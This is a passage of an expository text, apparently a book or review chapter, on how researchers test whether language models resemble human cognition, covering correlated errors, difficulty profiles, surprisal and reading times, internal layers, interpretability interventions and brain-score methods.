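Shared training text also makes models resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. So when dozens of models make the same human-like mistake, as in the study of everyday reasoning, their results are not independent confirmations.

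One way to check for copying is to change an item so that people's answers change, and see whether the model's answers change with them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) did this with moral judgments. Four models matched people well on 30 scenarios that were close to their training text or contained in it. The researchers then altered the wording slightly. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of *rightfully* convicted prisoners than of *wrongfully* convicted ones, but the models mostly rated the two alike. The models also disapproved of traps for both rats and cats.

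These were judgments, not errors. The models also included older ones such as GPT-3.5, so current models may follow such changes better. The same method can be used to study mistakes. A model that shares people's difficulty with the Snoopy question should do better when *mouse* replaces *cat*, while one that has only learned to expect *Peanuts* after any mention of Snoopy should give the same answer to both.

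## Whether models find hard what people find hard

Lake and Murphy's second test is whether the things people find difficult are also difficult for the model. Researchers compare two difficulty profiles, one for people and one for the model, which order the same items from easy to hard. This can work even when a model answers every question correctly and leaves no mistakes to compare with people's, because it may still have had more trouble with some questions than with others.

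Difficulty is fairly simple to measure in people, who take longer over hard items and get them wrong more often. Speed is of little use as a measure for a language model, because the model uses the same number of layers for every token, however hard the question. Researchers therefore need another measure, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer. Much of the disagreement about difficulty profiles comes from the choice of measure.

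### Searching a list one by one or all at once

Sternberg's participants had to judge whether a new item was on a list they had memorized. Suppose that comparing the new item with one list item takes *b* milliseconds, and that everything else, such as seeing the item and pressing a key, takes *a*. Someone who checks all *n* items one by one needs

T = a + b × n

whether the answer is yes or no. Someone who stops at a match needs, on average, this long for a "yes":

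T = a + b × (n + 1) / 2

With *a* = 400, *b* = 40 and six items, the two predictions are 640 and 540 milliseconds. Each extra item slowed Sternberg's participants by the same amount for both answers, which fits the first formula.

But the first formula doesn't require people to check items one by one, as James Townsend pointed out in 1971. Suppose they compare all the items at once but divide a fixed capacity among them. With six items, each comparison runs at a sixth of full speed and takes 240 milliseconds. All six finish together, so the total is again 640 milliseconds. Dawson uses this case to show how psychologists can infer opposite processes from the same results.

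Sternberg's response times are still evidence against a simple search that stops at the first match. Difficulty profiles can generally rule out some processes, but a match leaves open every process that predicts the same profile. A mismatch between a model and people can be more informative, provided that the model's difficulty was measured sensibly.

Difficulty can also be measured by accuracy instead of time. Dawson trained very simple neural networks to estimate the chance of a reward from combinations of two cues. The networks performed by far the worst when the rule required exactly one cue to be present and the chance of a reward was low. People were also more accurate in the conditions where the networks did well, and Dawson proposed the network as a plausible model of how people learn probabilities. But the experiment had only four conditions (two rules at two levels of probability),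 so two unrelated systems would share their worst condition a quarter of the time.

### Priming, size and number

People recognize a word faster after a related one, an effect called *priming*. In a typical experiment, participants decide faster that *nurse* is a real word after seeing *doctor* than after seeing *bread*. The usual linking hypothesis is that the speedup grows with the cosine between the two words' vectors. In 2017, Paweł Mandera, Emmanuel Keuleers and Marc Brysbaert compared how well several kinds of word vectors predicted a large collection of priming times. Vectors learned by predicting words usually fitted the times better than vectors built from counts of which words occur together.

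Priming is a poor way to tell whether a model has captured similarity or association, because both speed up people's responses. Margery Lucas's meta-analysis of priming experiments (2000) found that words related in meaning prime each other even when people don't associate them, and that association adds to the effect. Mixing similarity with association lowered models' scores on SimLex-999, but it may help them predict priming.

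The speedup for a single pair of words is also hard to measure, since it is the difference between two noisy averages. Suppose that individual responses vary with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and that 30 people respond to *nurse* after each of the two words. The standard error of the difference is then

100 × √(2/30) ≈ 26 milliseconds

which may be as large as the speedup itself. The noise ceiling for single pairs is then low, and even a model with perfectly human meanings would fit the data badly.

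In other experiments, people judge a single property of a thing. *Items Outperform Adjectives in a Computational Model of Binary Semantic Classification* (Diachek, Brown-Schmidt and Polyn, 2023) models an experiment in which 42 people judged whether things were bigger or smaller than a shoebox, or whether they were living or nonliving. For size, the model averages the vectors of words that every participant had called big, such as those for large animals or buildings. It then subtracts the average for the small things to get a direction that runs from small to big. To classify a new word, the model multiplies the word's vector by this direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products, with a high total counting as evidence for "big".

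Diachek and colleagues used an accumulator to turn the evidence into a response time. A counter for each answer rises steadily until one reaches a threshold, and stronger evidence makes a counter rise faster. The model should therefore classify a house as "big" quickly and take longer to classify a dog. The participants' instructions gave *dog* as an example of an unclear case, since only a small dog fits in a shoebox. The model classified more than 1,500 words about as well as people did, and it also predicted response times.

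This is good evidence that word vectors contain information about size, although no single number in a vector represents it. But the model needed the participants' own judgments to find the direction from small to big, and a version that used only adjectives, such as *huge* and *tiny*, did worse. Diachek and colleagues consider the possibility that people have a second system of knowledge about properties, which lets them recall big things directly.

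People take longer to compare close numbers, such as 8 and 9, than distant ones, which psychologists call the distance effect. In 2023, Raj Sanjay Shah, Sashank Varma and colleagues looked for this effect in language models, assuming that more similar vectors for two numbers would mean a slower response. They found surprisingly human-like patterns in models with several different architectures.

The result is weaker evidence about how a model compares numbers. Numbers that are close together also appear in similar sentences, so their vectors would be similar even if the model never used those vectors to decide which number is larger. The linking hypothesis also assumes that a high cosine predicts a slow response, whereas in priming it predicts a fast one. Both directions are defensible, since similarity between two words can make the second easier to recognize but also make it harder to choose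 between them. But a researcher who picked the direction after seeing the data could count either result as a success.

### From surprisal to reading time

Reading gives researchers a measure of difficulty for every word. In self-paced reading, people press a key to see each new word, and the computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking, a camera records how long the eyes stay on each word. Surprisal theory, developed by John Hale and Roger Levy in the 2000s, predicts that a word's reading time rises in proportion to its surprisal:

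extra time = k × surprisal

A word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 0.01 has 6.6 bits. Nathaniel Smith and Levy estimated in 2013 that *k*, the reading time added by each bit, is a little under 4 milliseconds. At 4 milliseconds per bit, surprisal adds 4 milliseconds to the reading time of the first word and about 27 to that of the second.

Under the formula, halving a word's probability always adds one bit, so going from 0.02 to 0.01 should slow readers as much as going from 0.5 to 0.25. This is a strong claim, because it requires readers to be sensitive to differences between words they hardly expected.

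Long words and rare words also slow readers down, so researchers usually fit an equation that predicts reading times from features such as word length, then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the fit improves. They often include the surprisal of the previous word or two, because an unexpected word can affect reading times on the words after it.

### Larger models and a worse fit

For some years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in newer models. They tested 17 GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models with about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace and from ten people whose eye movements were tracked while they read 67 newspaper editorials.

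In all three families, the smallest model improved the fit to reading times the most, and each larger model improved it less. This pattern held for both the stories and the editorials. But size wasn't the only factor, since an OPT model predicted text and fitted reading times better than a GPT-2 model of similar size, possibly because it had learned from more text.

The amount of training text explains how both trends can be real. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, trained models of different sizes on varying amounts of text. Most models of a present-day size fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, then moved away from human expectations. Oh and Schuler estimate that GPT-2 was trained on about 15 billion tokens and OPT on about 180 billion, so both families were well past that point.

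Oh and Schuler also looked at which words had the largest prediction errors. The larger the model, the more it underpredicted reading times for nouns and adjectives, particularly names. It overpredicted them for function words such as *might* and *and*. Large models' training text probably includes many names that most readers don't know, so the models can predict those names from context. A reader who has never heard of a politician will slow down at the name, even though the model gives it a high probability. The errors on function words look like a side effect of the equation having one slope for all words, so that overprediction elsewhere offsets underprediction for names.

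Another possible explanation was that large models had already seen the test texts during training. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) ruled this out. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) found that larger models still fitted worse after researchers carefully removed any such overlap from the training text.

Readers may also rely on simpler statistics than large models do. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) argues that the models that best predict reading times resemble n-gram models, which estimate a word's probability from only the last word or two. It cites a consistent finding that adding word and word-pair frequencies to an equation that predicts reading times from surprisal helps more when the language model is better at predicting text. The frequencies seem to restore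 something that the better model's surprisal has lost.

The poorer fit doesn't necessarily mean that large models have less human-like word meanings. Someone who follows politics closely would also find fewer names surprising than the average participant, but that wouldn't show that they understand *minister* differently. Reading times depend on everything that makes a word predictable, including facts about the world, so a model can diverge from readers because it contains more factual information than they have. It is still a poor substitute for an ordinary reader for predicting reading times.

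### Misleading sentence openings

Surprisal has a more serious problem with misleading sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen showed in 2021 that it severely underpredicts the slowdown at words like *ran*. They estimated the slope *k* from the experiment's ordinary sentences and used it to predict reading times for the misleading ones, because the same slope should work for both if surprisal were the whole explanation.

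The gap is too large for a small adjustment to close. Suppose that readers take 60 milliseconds longer at *ran* when there is no comma after *hunted* to prevent the misreading. With a slope of 4 milliseconds per bit, the surprisal of *ran* would have to be 15 bits higher without the comma, so the model would have to assign the word a probability 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times lower. If the probability is 16 times lower, the formula predicts a slowdown of 16 milliseconds.

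Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with reading times from 2,000 people and several kinds of complex sentences. Two models with different designs again greatly underpredicted the slowdowns. They also failed to predict which kinds of misleading sentence were harder. This second failure matters more for the difficulty profile, because a model could underpredict every slowdown and still rank the sentences correctly.

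One explanation is that models keep several readings of a sentence open while people commit to one, much as Townsend's parallel search differs from checking one item at a time. Suppose that *ran* has a probability of 0.0001 if the man is hunting the deer and 0.05 if he isn't. A reader who has settled on the wrong reading meets a surprisal of 13.3 bits. A model that gives the wrong reading a weight of 80 percent and the right one 20 percent gets

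0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01

which is only 6.6 bits. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tests this explanation with a model that builds a sentence's grammatical structure as it reads. The researchers could force the model down the misleading path or let it keep the alternatives in parallel, and compare the predicted reading times. Another possibility is that readers do extra work to repair their first interpretation, and that no measure of expectation would include it.

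These sentences mainly test how a model handles grammar, and a model could fail on them even if its representations of *deer* and *hunt* were good. They are stronger evidence against the claim that reading is only predicting the next word.

### Predictions from earlier layers

All the results so far used the probabilities that a model produces after its last layer. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, argued that this choice made large models look less human than they are. They took the vector for the latest word from a middle layer, skipped the remaining layers, and applied the step that normally follows the last layer, which turns a vector into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. Doing this at each layer gives a separate surprisal for the next word.

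They did this for 21 models and 15 sets of human data. An inner layer usually fitted better than the last one, and inner layers of large models fitted as well as or better than small models. Which layers were best depended on the measure. The table shows how much surprisal improved the fit to four sets of data, from the first fifth of a model's layers to the last:

| Human measure | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
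|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye fixations, newspaper text | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, same stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| Self-paced reading, separate sentences | 7.4 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

In the maze task, readers choose at each step between two words, only one of which plausibly continues the sentence. The task is slower than ordinary reading and requires a fuller understanding of each word. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that early layers correspond to quick, shallow stages of human reading and late layers to slower, deeper ones. Later layers were also often better at predicting a slower electrical response of the brain to unexpected words.

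The last row of the table doesn't fit this account. Self-paced reading is supposed to be a quick measure, yet later layers did better on a set of separate sentences. Being able to choose the layer also gives researchers more chances to match the data, many more with a 64-layer model than with a 6-layer one. Landauer and Dumais had a similar freedom with LSA, because they could choose how far to compress its vectors. The steady rise or fall across neighboring layers makes a lucky match less likely, but a stricter test would choose the layer using one set of readers and check it on another.

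An early layer has done less to combine a word with its context, so its predictions may resemble those of a smaller model or an n-gram model. If so, the good fit of both early layers and n-gram-like models could mean that ordinary reading draws on fairly simple expectations.

Kuribayashi and colleagues say their argument is separate from the criticism about complex sentences. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites a later finding by Kuribayashi's group that shallow layers better fit natural reading, while deep layers better fit the difficulty of demanding grammar. If so, no single layer best fits both. A model of reading that used both shallow and deep layers would also have to explain when a reader switches from shallow to deep processing.

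### Exam questions that students find hard

Exam boards know how hard their questions are because thousands of students have answered them, which makes exams a convenient source of difficulty profiles. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave four sets of questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and treated the models as a class of students. They estimated how hard each question was for the models with the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

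P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker and β the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 0.5. When ability is 2 points higher, it is 0.88. The researchers then correlated each question's difficulty for models with its difficulty for students, and counted how often a question was hard for one group and easy for the other:

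| Questions | Rank correlation | Among the hardest third for students, solved by over 90% of models | Among the easiest third for students, failed by most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT math | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

Models often solved questions that students found hard, but there were hardly any easy questions that most models failed. The mismatch was largest for medical questions, probably because many of them are hard for students who have forgotten or never learned a fact, and models can recall a great many facts.

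The correlations are low partly because the models score high. On 75.6 percent of the medical questions, at most two of the 21 models failed, so the difficulty ranking of these questions depends on one or two errors by the weakest models. Comparing only questions that about half the models can solve would be fairer, but it would leave out most of the exam.

The probability a model gives the right answer is a finer measure of difficulty than whether the model answers correctly. Two models may both choose the right option, but one that gives it a probability of 45 percent was closer to choosing something else than one that gives it 95 percent. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, compared the two measures in 13 models on two medical exams. Using the best model for each measure, the probability of the right answer correlated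 with difficulty for examinees at 0.33 on one exam and 0.39 on the other, while being right or wrong correlated at 0.27 on both. The gain is modest, and most of what makes a question hard for medical students remains unexplained.

Medical exams test much besides word meaning. Two sets of puzzles test it more directly. In the picture puzzles of *CREATE* (2026), the solver has to find the concept that several images share. Fewer of the 11 models tended to solve the puzzles that participants rated as harder, with a correlation of −0.33. With the simplest instructions, participants and models both solved 30 puzzles, only participants solved 26, only models solved 9, and neither solved 15. The kappa is about 0.13, so whether any person solved a puzzle only weakly predicts whether any model did.

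*The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles, each with three human judgments. Models generally did better on puzzles where more of the judgments were correct. Aya Expanse, a model with 32 billion parameters, solved 17.8 percent of the puzzles where none of the three judgments was correct and 46.8 percent of those where all three were. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles where none was correct. The researchers looked through these by hand and found no single reason for the model's success. It seemed to be better at coming up with candidate answers and choosing among them, which is a difference in skill rather than a different idea of what the words mean.

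### Questions that people find easy

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that are easy for people but that leading models sometimes get wrong. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23 percent.

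The models can answer the questions. The five best solved every group of four related questions when one success in four tries was enough. Their scores fell only when they had to give 16 correct answers in a row, four for each question.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, according to Faisal. If its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70 percent of the groups (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so in 92.4 percent, so its errors must be concentrated in a few groups that it fails repeatedly, and it almost never makes mistakes on the rest. The questions it repeatedly gets wrong are easy for people.

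However, people may not do better overall than models. Faisal reports that four people tried each starting question and averaged 90.8 percent on one attempt. This figure overstates their accuracy, since the exam kept only questions that at least three of the four had answered correctly. The best models scored higher on a single try, though their score also includes the variants of each question. The human figure doesn't show how often people would get all 16 answers right. If their errors fell at random, they would do so about 21 percent of the time, but people who understand a question probably get most of its variants right too.

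*HumanVQA* (2026) gives a better idea of how common this kind of mismatch is, because Kelly and colleagues picked their questions for it. *HumanVQA* compared people and models on questions from existing tests of image understanding. For 518 of the questions, at least 85 percent of participants answered correctly. Eleven strong models all solved 261 of these, and only two of the 518 were answered incorrectly by nine or more models. So when a question was easy for people but some model got it wrong, usually only a few models did. All eleven models also solved 18 questions that at most half of the participants got right.

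Nearly all of this concerns seeing rather than meaning, so it is weak evidence about how the models represent words.

### Written reasoning as a measure of effort

For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the length of that reasoning is another measure of effort. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the number of tokens that reasoning models wrote with the time people took on the same problems, across several kinds of reasoning task. The models tended to write more on problems that took people longer. Unlike the number of layers, the length of the reasoning can vary from one question to the next, which makes it more like thinking time.

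Part of the match between how much a model writes and how hard people find a problem would arise with almost any solver, since adding ten numbers takes more steps than adding two for a person, a model or a calculator program. Comparing problems that take the same number of steps is more informative, for example two logic puzzles of equal length, one of which people find much harder. The length of a model's reasoning also depends on its training and on settings that control how much it reasons, so a model may write a great deal about an easy question.

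Asking a model how hard a question is doesn't measure how hard the model finds it, just as a good math teacher can know that pupils struggle with fractions without struggling with them herself. The models in Li and colleagues' study could barely predict which questions they would fail. On average, a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only 56 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Models also tend to underestimate how hard exams are. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) found this with ten models on 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found it with GPT-5.4 on a reading and writing test.

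The ratings do contain some information about people. Xiong and colleagues asked models which of two medical questions was harder and combined the answers into a ranking. The best model's ranking correlated with how hard examinees found the questions at 0.42 on one exam and 0.44 on the other. The probability the models gave to the right answer correlated less well. A model can therefore partly predict what people find hard without finding it hard itself, as a teacher can. Only evidence that a model finds the same questions hard bears on whether it works through them as people do.

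## Evidence from inside models and brains

Newell and Simon's program matched about 80 percent of the steps that one person reported while solving a letter puzzle. The program was a production system, a set of if-then rules that all check the same memory. When the contents of memory satisfy one rule's condition, that rule changes the contents, and then all the rules check the memory again. Dawson explains that running such a program produces a map of its states, which researchers can compare with the map they drew from the person's remarks.

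Language models leave no such record. The closest equivalent to a person's remarks is the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and de Varda and colleagues found that its length predicts how long people take. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that inferring human-like reasoning from this result assumes a causal link, which a correlation can't establish. Length also doesn't show which steps a solver took. Newell and Simon compared the states that the person and the program passed through, whereas two solvers could write equally long solutions without sharing a step.

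The vectors that pass from layer to layer are a better candidate for the model's semantic representations, because the model computes every answer from them. But they are lists of numbers, so researchers have to translate them before comparing them with human behavior.

### Tempting wrong answers

Asked for the capital of Illinois, many people think of Chicago before they think of Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for something similar between a model's first layer and its last. They turned the vector at each layer into word probabilities as if it had come from the last layer, as Kuribayashi and colleagues did for reading times. At each layer they then calculated

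preference = log p(right answer) − log p(tempting answer)

which is positive when the right answer is ahead. They derived two measures from it. *Time to decision* is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead. *Change of mind* is

min(0, final preference) − lowest preference

or 0 if the tempting answer was never ahead. Suppose that the preferences in a five-layer model are −0.5, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The time to decision is layer 4, and the change of mind is 0 − (−2) = 2. If the last preference were −1 instead of 3, the change of mind would be only 1, because the model would have recovered only part of the way.

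Hu and colleagues applied these measures to 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer and others did not, such as the capital of France, for which Marseille is not tempting. They also used typical and atypical animals (a salmon is a fish, but a whale is a mammal), people whose profession clashed with a gender stereotype, and logical arguments whose conclusions clashed with common beliefs. Both measures were generally higher when there was a tempting wrong answer, although change of mind didn't follow this pattern for the professions or the arguments.

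The pattern depended on model size. For capitals with a tempting alternative, GPT-2 favored the tempting city throughout its layers, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 favored it in the middle layers and the right city later, and the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, favored the right city throughout. So the largest model can give the same answer as a person who hesitated over Chicago while showing no sign of hesitation, which is weak equivalence without strong equivalence.

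A second experiment compared the layers with people's behavior. Fifty-six people typed the capitals while a computer logged every keystroke, including deletions, and 41 others chose between the right city and a tempting wrong one. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 108 people moved a cursor from an animal's name to one of two categories. A path that bends toward *fish* on its way to *mammal* is a sign that the wrong answer was competing with the right one.

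Hu and colleagues first predicted these human measures from the probabilities at the model's last layer. They then added measures that summarize change across all the layers, such as the time to decision. Adding these often improved predictions of accuracy, response time and competition between answers, even when the baseline used a middle layer instead of the last. Larger models predicted people better on the logical arguments and the choices between two cities, but worse on the animals.

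The path through a model's layers is better evidence about processing than matching answers, since it contains information about human behavior that the final probabilities lack. It is still much less detailed than a protocol analysis, because Newell and Simon compared a long sequence of states, while Hu and colleagues reduce each path to a single number. Hu and colleagues also tried many combinations of model, measure and human behavior, many of which predicted almost nothing. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single success, because improvements appeared across several tasks and in image-recognition models.

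### Whether a model uses the information it contains

If a middle layer gives Chicago a high probability, its vector contains information that points to Chicago, but later layers may not use it. Researchers can even find information that no part of the model could use. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with its weights still set at random. An operation in its first layer makes the numbers in each word's vector slightly positive on average. When researchers add up the vectors of all the words in a sentence, this excess grows with every word, so the total indicates the sentence's length. The untrained model can't use that information because it can't yet do anything with language.

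*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes the same distinction for sparse autoencoders, a popular research tool. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's vector as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. One feature might be active whenever a text mentions Paris, but that alone doesn't show that it contributes to the model's answers. To find out, researchers have to change the feature and measure how the output changes.

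*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested how groups of features affect a language model's handling of months and weekdays. The researchers found the group that best separated month names from other words, then removed that group's contribution to the model's vectors. The score for months fell from 86.1 to 40.9 percent. Removing any of three control groups, including a random one, left the score between 84.7 and 86.1 percent. Strengthening the selected group raised the score from 5.6 to 78.7 percent, and weekdays gave similar results. In one model, Mistral, a single group also preserved the circular order of the months, in which January follows December.

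Any large change to a vector can disturb the output, so control removals matter. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) paired 100 meaning-related features in each sampled layer with unrelated features of about the same strength that were active on the same text. Removing the meaning-related features had a clearly greater effect on the words they stood for.

Researchers can also replace a component instead of removing it. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) splits a sentence's vector into a part that stays the same across paraphrases, which should carry the meaning, and a remainder. Replacing the first part with the one from a paraphrase hardly changed the model's next-word probabilities, while using one from a sentence with a different meaning changed them much more. The paraphrase result follows partly from the method, which looks for a part that paraphrases share.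 The larger change is more informative because it shows that the model uses this part to choose its next word.

Some components perform a function rather than store a meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* separates features tied to particular information, such as Paris, from features that perform a function whatever the information is. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) removed groups of features that tend to be active together in Gemma 2, a small Google model, and found something similar. For most combinations of a concept and a relation, only a few groups had a significant effect. With the word *love* in different languages, the most important groups corresponded either to the word or to the language. This looks like a separation between what a word means and what the model has to do with it, the distinction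 that Collins and Quillian's critics couldn't make from response times.

These interventions can show that a model uses a component that responds to months, but none of them involved people. A calendar program also has a component for months, and it is not a theory of how people know what *March* means. The circular order is a little closer to evidence about people, who also know that the months repeat, but a model could learn the order from any text about dates.

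Neuroscientists find a person's language network by checking which brain regions respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that applied the same test to 18 language models. The test identified units that responded selectively to language, and disabling them damaged the models' language performance far more than disabling random units did. These units also matched activity in the human language network better than random units did. However, the test selects units by how they respond to sentences, so two systems could both have such units and use them quite differently.

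### How researchers fit a model to brain recordings

The psychologist John Anderson held that only physiological data could settle which representation people use. Much of the physiological evidence on language models comes from functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of the brain called voxels. The most disputed data come from people reading short passages in a scanner. In one experiment, nine people read 96 passages of four sentences each, and in another, six people read 72 passages. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds.

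A *brain score* measures how well a model's vectors predict these responses. Researchers compute it in five steps:

1. They give the model the same sentences, each with the earlier sentences of its passage. At every layer they combine the vectors of a sentence's tokens into one, for example by adding them up. In GPT2-XL, the result is 1,600 numbers per sentence.
2. They set some sentences aside.
3. For each voxel, they use the remaining sentences to find weights that turn the 1,600 numbers into a predicted response:

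   predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀x₁₆₀₀ + b

4. They use these weights to predict the responses to the sentences they set aside, and compare the predictions with the recordings.
5. They repeat this with other sentences set aside, average over voxels and people, and usually report the layer that did best.

Step 3 has far more weights than sentences, so it could fit the training data perfectly even if the model's numbers were meaningless. That is why only the sentences set aside count. Most researchers also use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimize

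Σ (response − prediction)² + λ Σ w²

The second term penalizes large weights, and a larger λ penalizes them more.

The comparison in step 4 can be a correlation or the share of variation explained:

R² = 1 − Σ (response − prediction)² / Σ (response − training average)²

Suppose a voxel's average response in training was 5. Four new sentences produce responses of 3, 5, 4 and 8, and the model predicts 4, 5, 5 and 6. The squared errors add up to 6, while always guessing the average would give 14, so R² = 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57. Real scores are much lower. Feghhi and colleagues obtained an average R² of about 0.03 for GPT2-XL in the language network. Scans are very noisy, so researchers often divide the score by a noise ceiling, which can turn a low raw score into a high corrected one.

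In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues published the result that made brain scores famous. They compared 43 models on three sets of data: the passage recordings, electrode recordings taken directly from the brain while people read separate sentences, and scans of people listening to stories. GPT2-XL did best, and on one set it explained essentially all of the variation up to the noise ceiling. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores. Some untrained models did surprisingly well too, and Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the networks' design might itself make them more like the brain.

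### Simple features with high brain scores

How researchers set sentences aside for testing in step 2 matters a great deal. Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled the sentences, so the model could train on three sentences of a passage and be tested on the fourth. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the words. A model can therefore predict the response to the fourth sentence well just from its closeness in time to the other three.

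In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) predicted brain responses from features that contained no information about the words. These features gave similar numbers to sentences from the same passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. When the researchers shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, GPT2-XL didn't predict brain responses significantly better than these features on any of the three data sets. The features also accounted for over 80 percent of what GPT2-XL explained on the passages and nearly all of it on the stories. When whole passages were set aside for testing, the features' score fell to zero, because their numbers for a new passage are unrelated to those for the training passages. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above zero.

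Testing on whole passages that were set aside, instead of shuffling sentences between training and test data, also reversed some conclusions. With shuffled sentences, GPT2-XL's early and late layers best predicted brain responses to the passages. With whole passages set aside, its middle layers did. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores also disappeared among models that use context. It remained only when the comparison included word vectors that ignore context, which do worse on both measures.

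Even a correctly measured score needs explaining, because a simpler set of features might predict the same responses. Feghhi and colleagues added features to their predictions one kind at a time. The table shows the percentage of variation explained in the two passage experiments. Every row except the last could also draw on the features above it:

| Features | 96 passages | 72 passages |
|---|---|---|
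| Sentence length and position in the passage | 1.34 | 3.14 |
| plus one fixed vector per word | 2.48 | 3.95 |
| plus vectors for word senses | 2.60 | 3.98 |
| plus sentence structure | 2.68 | 4.25 |
| plus GPT2-XL | 3.19 | 4.49 |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15 | 3.71 |

In the second experiment, length, position and fixed word vectors together did better than GPT2-XL alone. Adding GPT2-XL to all the other features helped only a little in either experiment.

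Two sets of features can overlap in what they explain, and researchers separate the overlap with a calculation called variance partitioning. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses it to compare Llama 2 with a set of readable meaning features. Call the language model's features L and the simpler ones S:

unique to L = R²(L and S together) − R²(S)

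unique to S = R²(L and S together) − R²(L)

shared = R²(L) + R²(S) − R²(L and S together)

If the language model explains 0.04 of the variation, the simple features explain 0.03 and both together explain 0.045, then 0.015 is unique to the language model, 0.005 is unique to the simple features and 0.025 is shared. The simple features therefore also explain 0.025/0.04, or about 63 percent, of what the language model explains.

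Hadidi and colleagues made a similar calculation for all three data sets, setting aside whole passages, sentences or stories for testing. On the passages, position, number of words and fixed word vectors accounted for over 85 percent of what GPT2-XL explained. Word position accounted for over 80 percent on the separate sentences, and position and word rate accounted for nearly all of it on the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4 percent of voxels for the passages. Three other language models gave similar results. Position and number of words accounted for over 98 percent of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained, which removes the main reason for thinking that the network's design makes it brain-like.

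Unlike sentence length, fixed word vectors are semantic representations. If they explain most of a language model's brain score, that counts against the claim that the model combines words as the brain does, but not against the claim that it represents the words' meanings as the brain does. Even this weaker claim is hard to test on the passages, because position and number of words accounted for about 55 percent of what the word vectors explained, and adding the word vectors made a significant difference in only 7.6 percent of voxels.

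A model's prediction of brain activity can still be meaningful when a word's position in the sentence predicts the same activity. In the recordings of separate sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, which the original researchers interpreted as the reader building up the sentence's meaning. Position would predict that rise whether or not position caused it. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the rise comes from position or from building up meaning.

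### How far the criticism reaches

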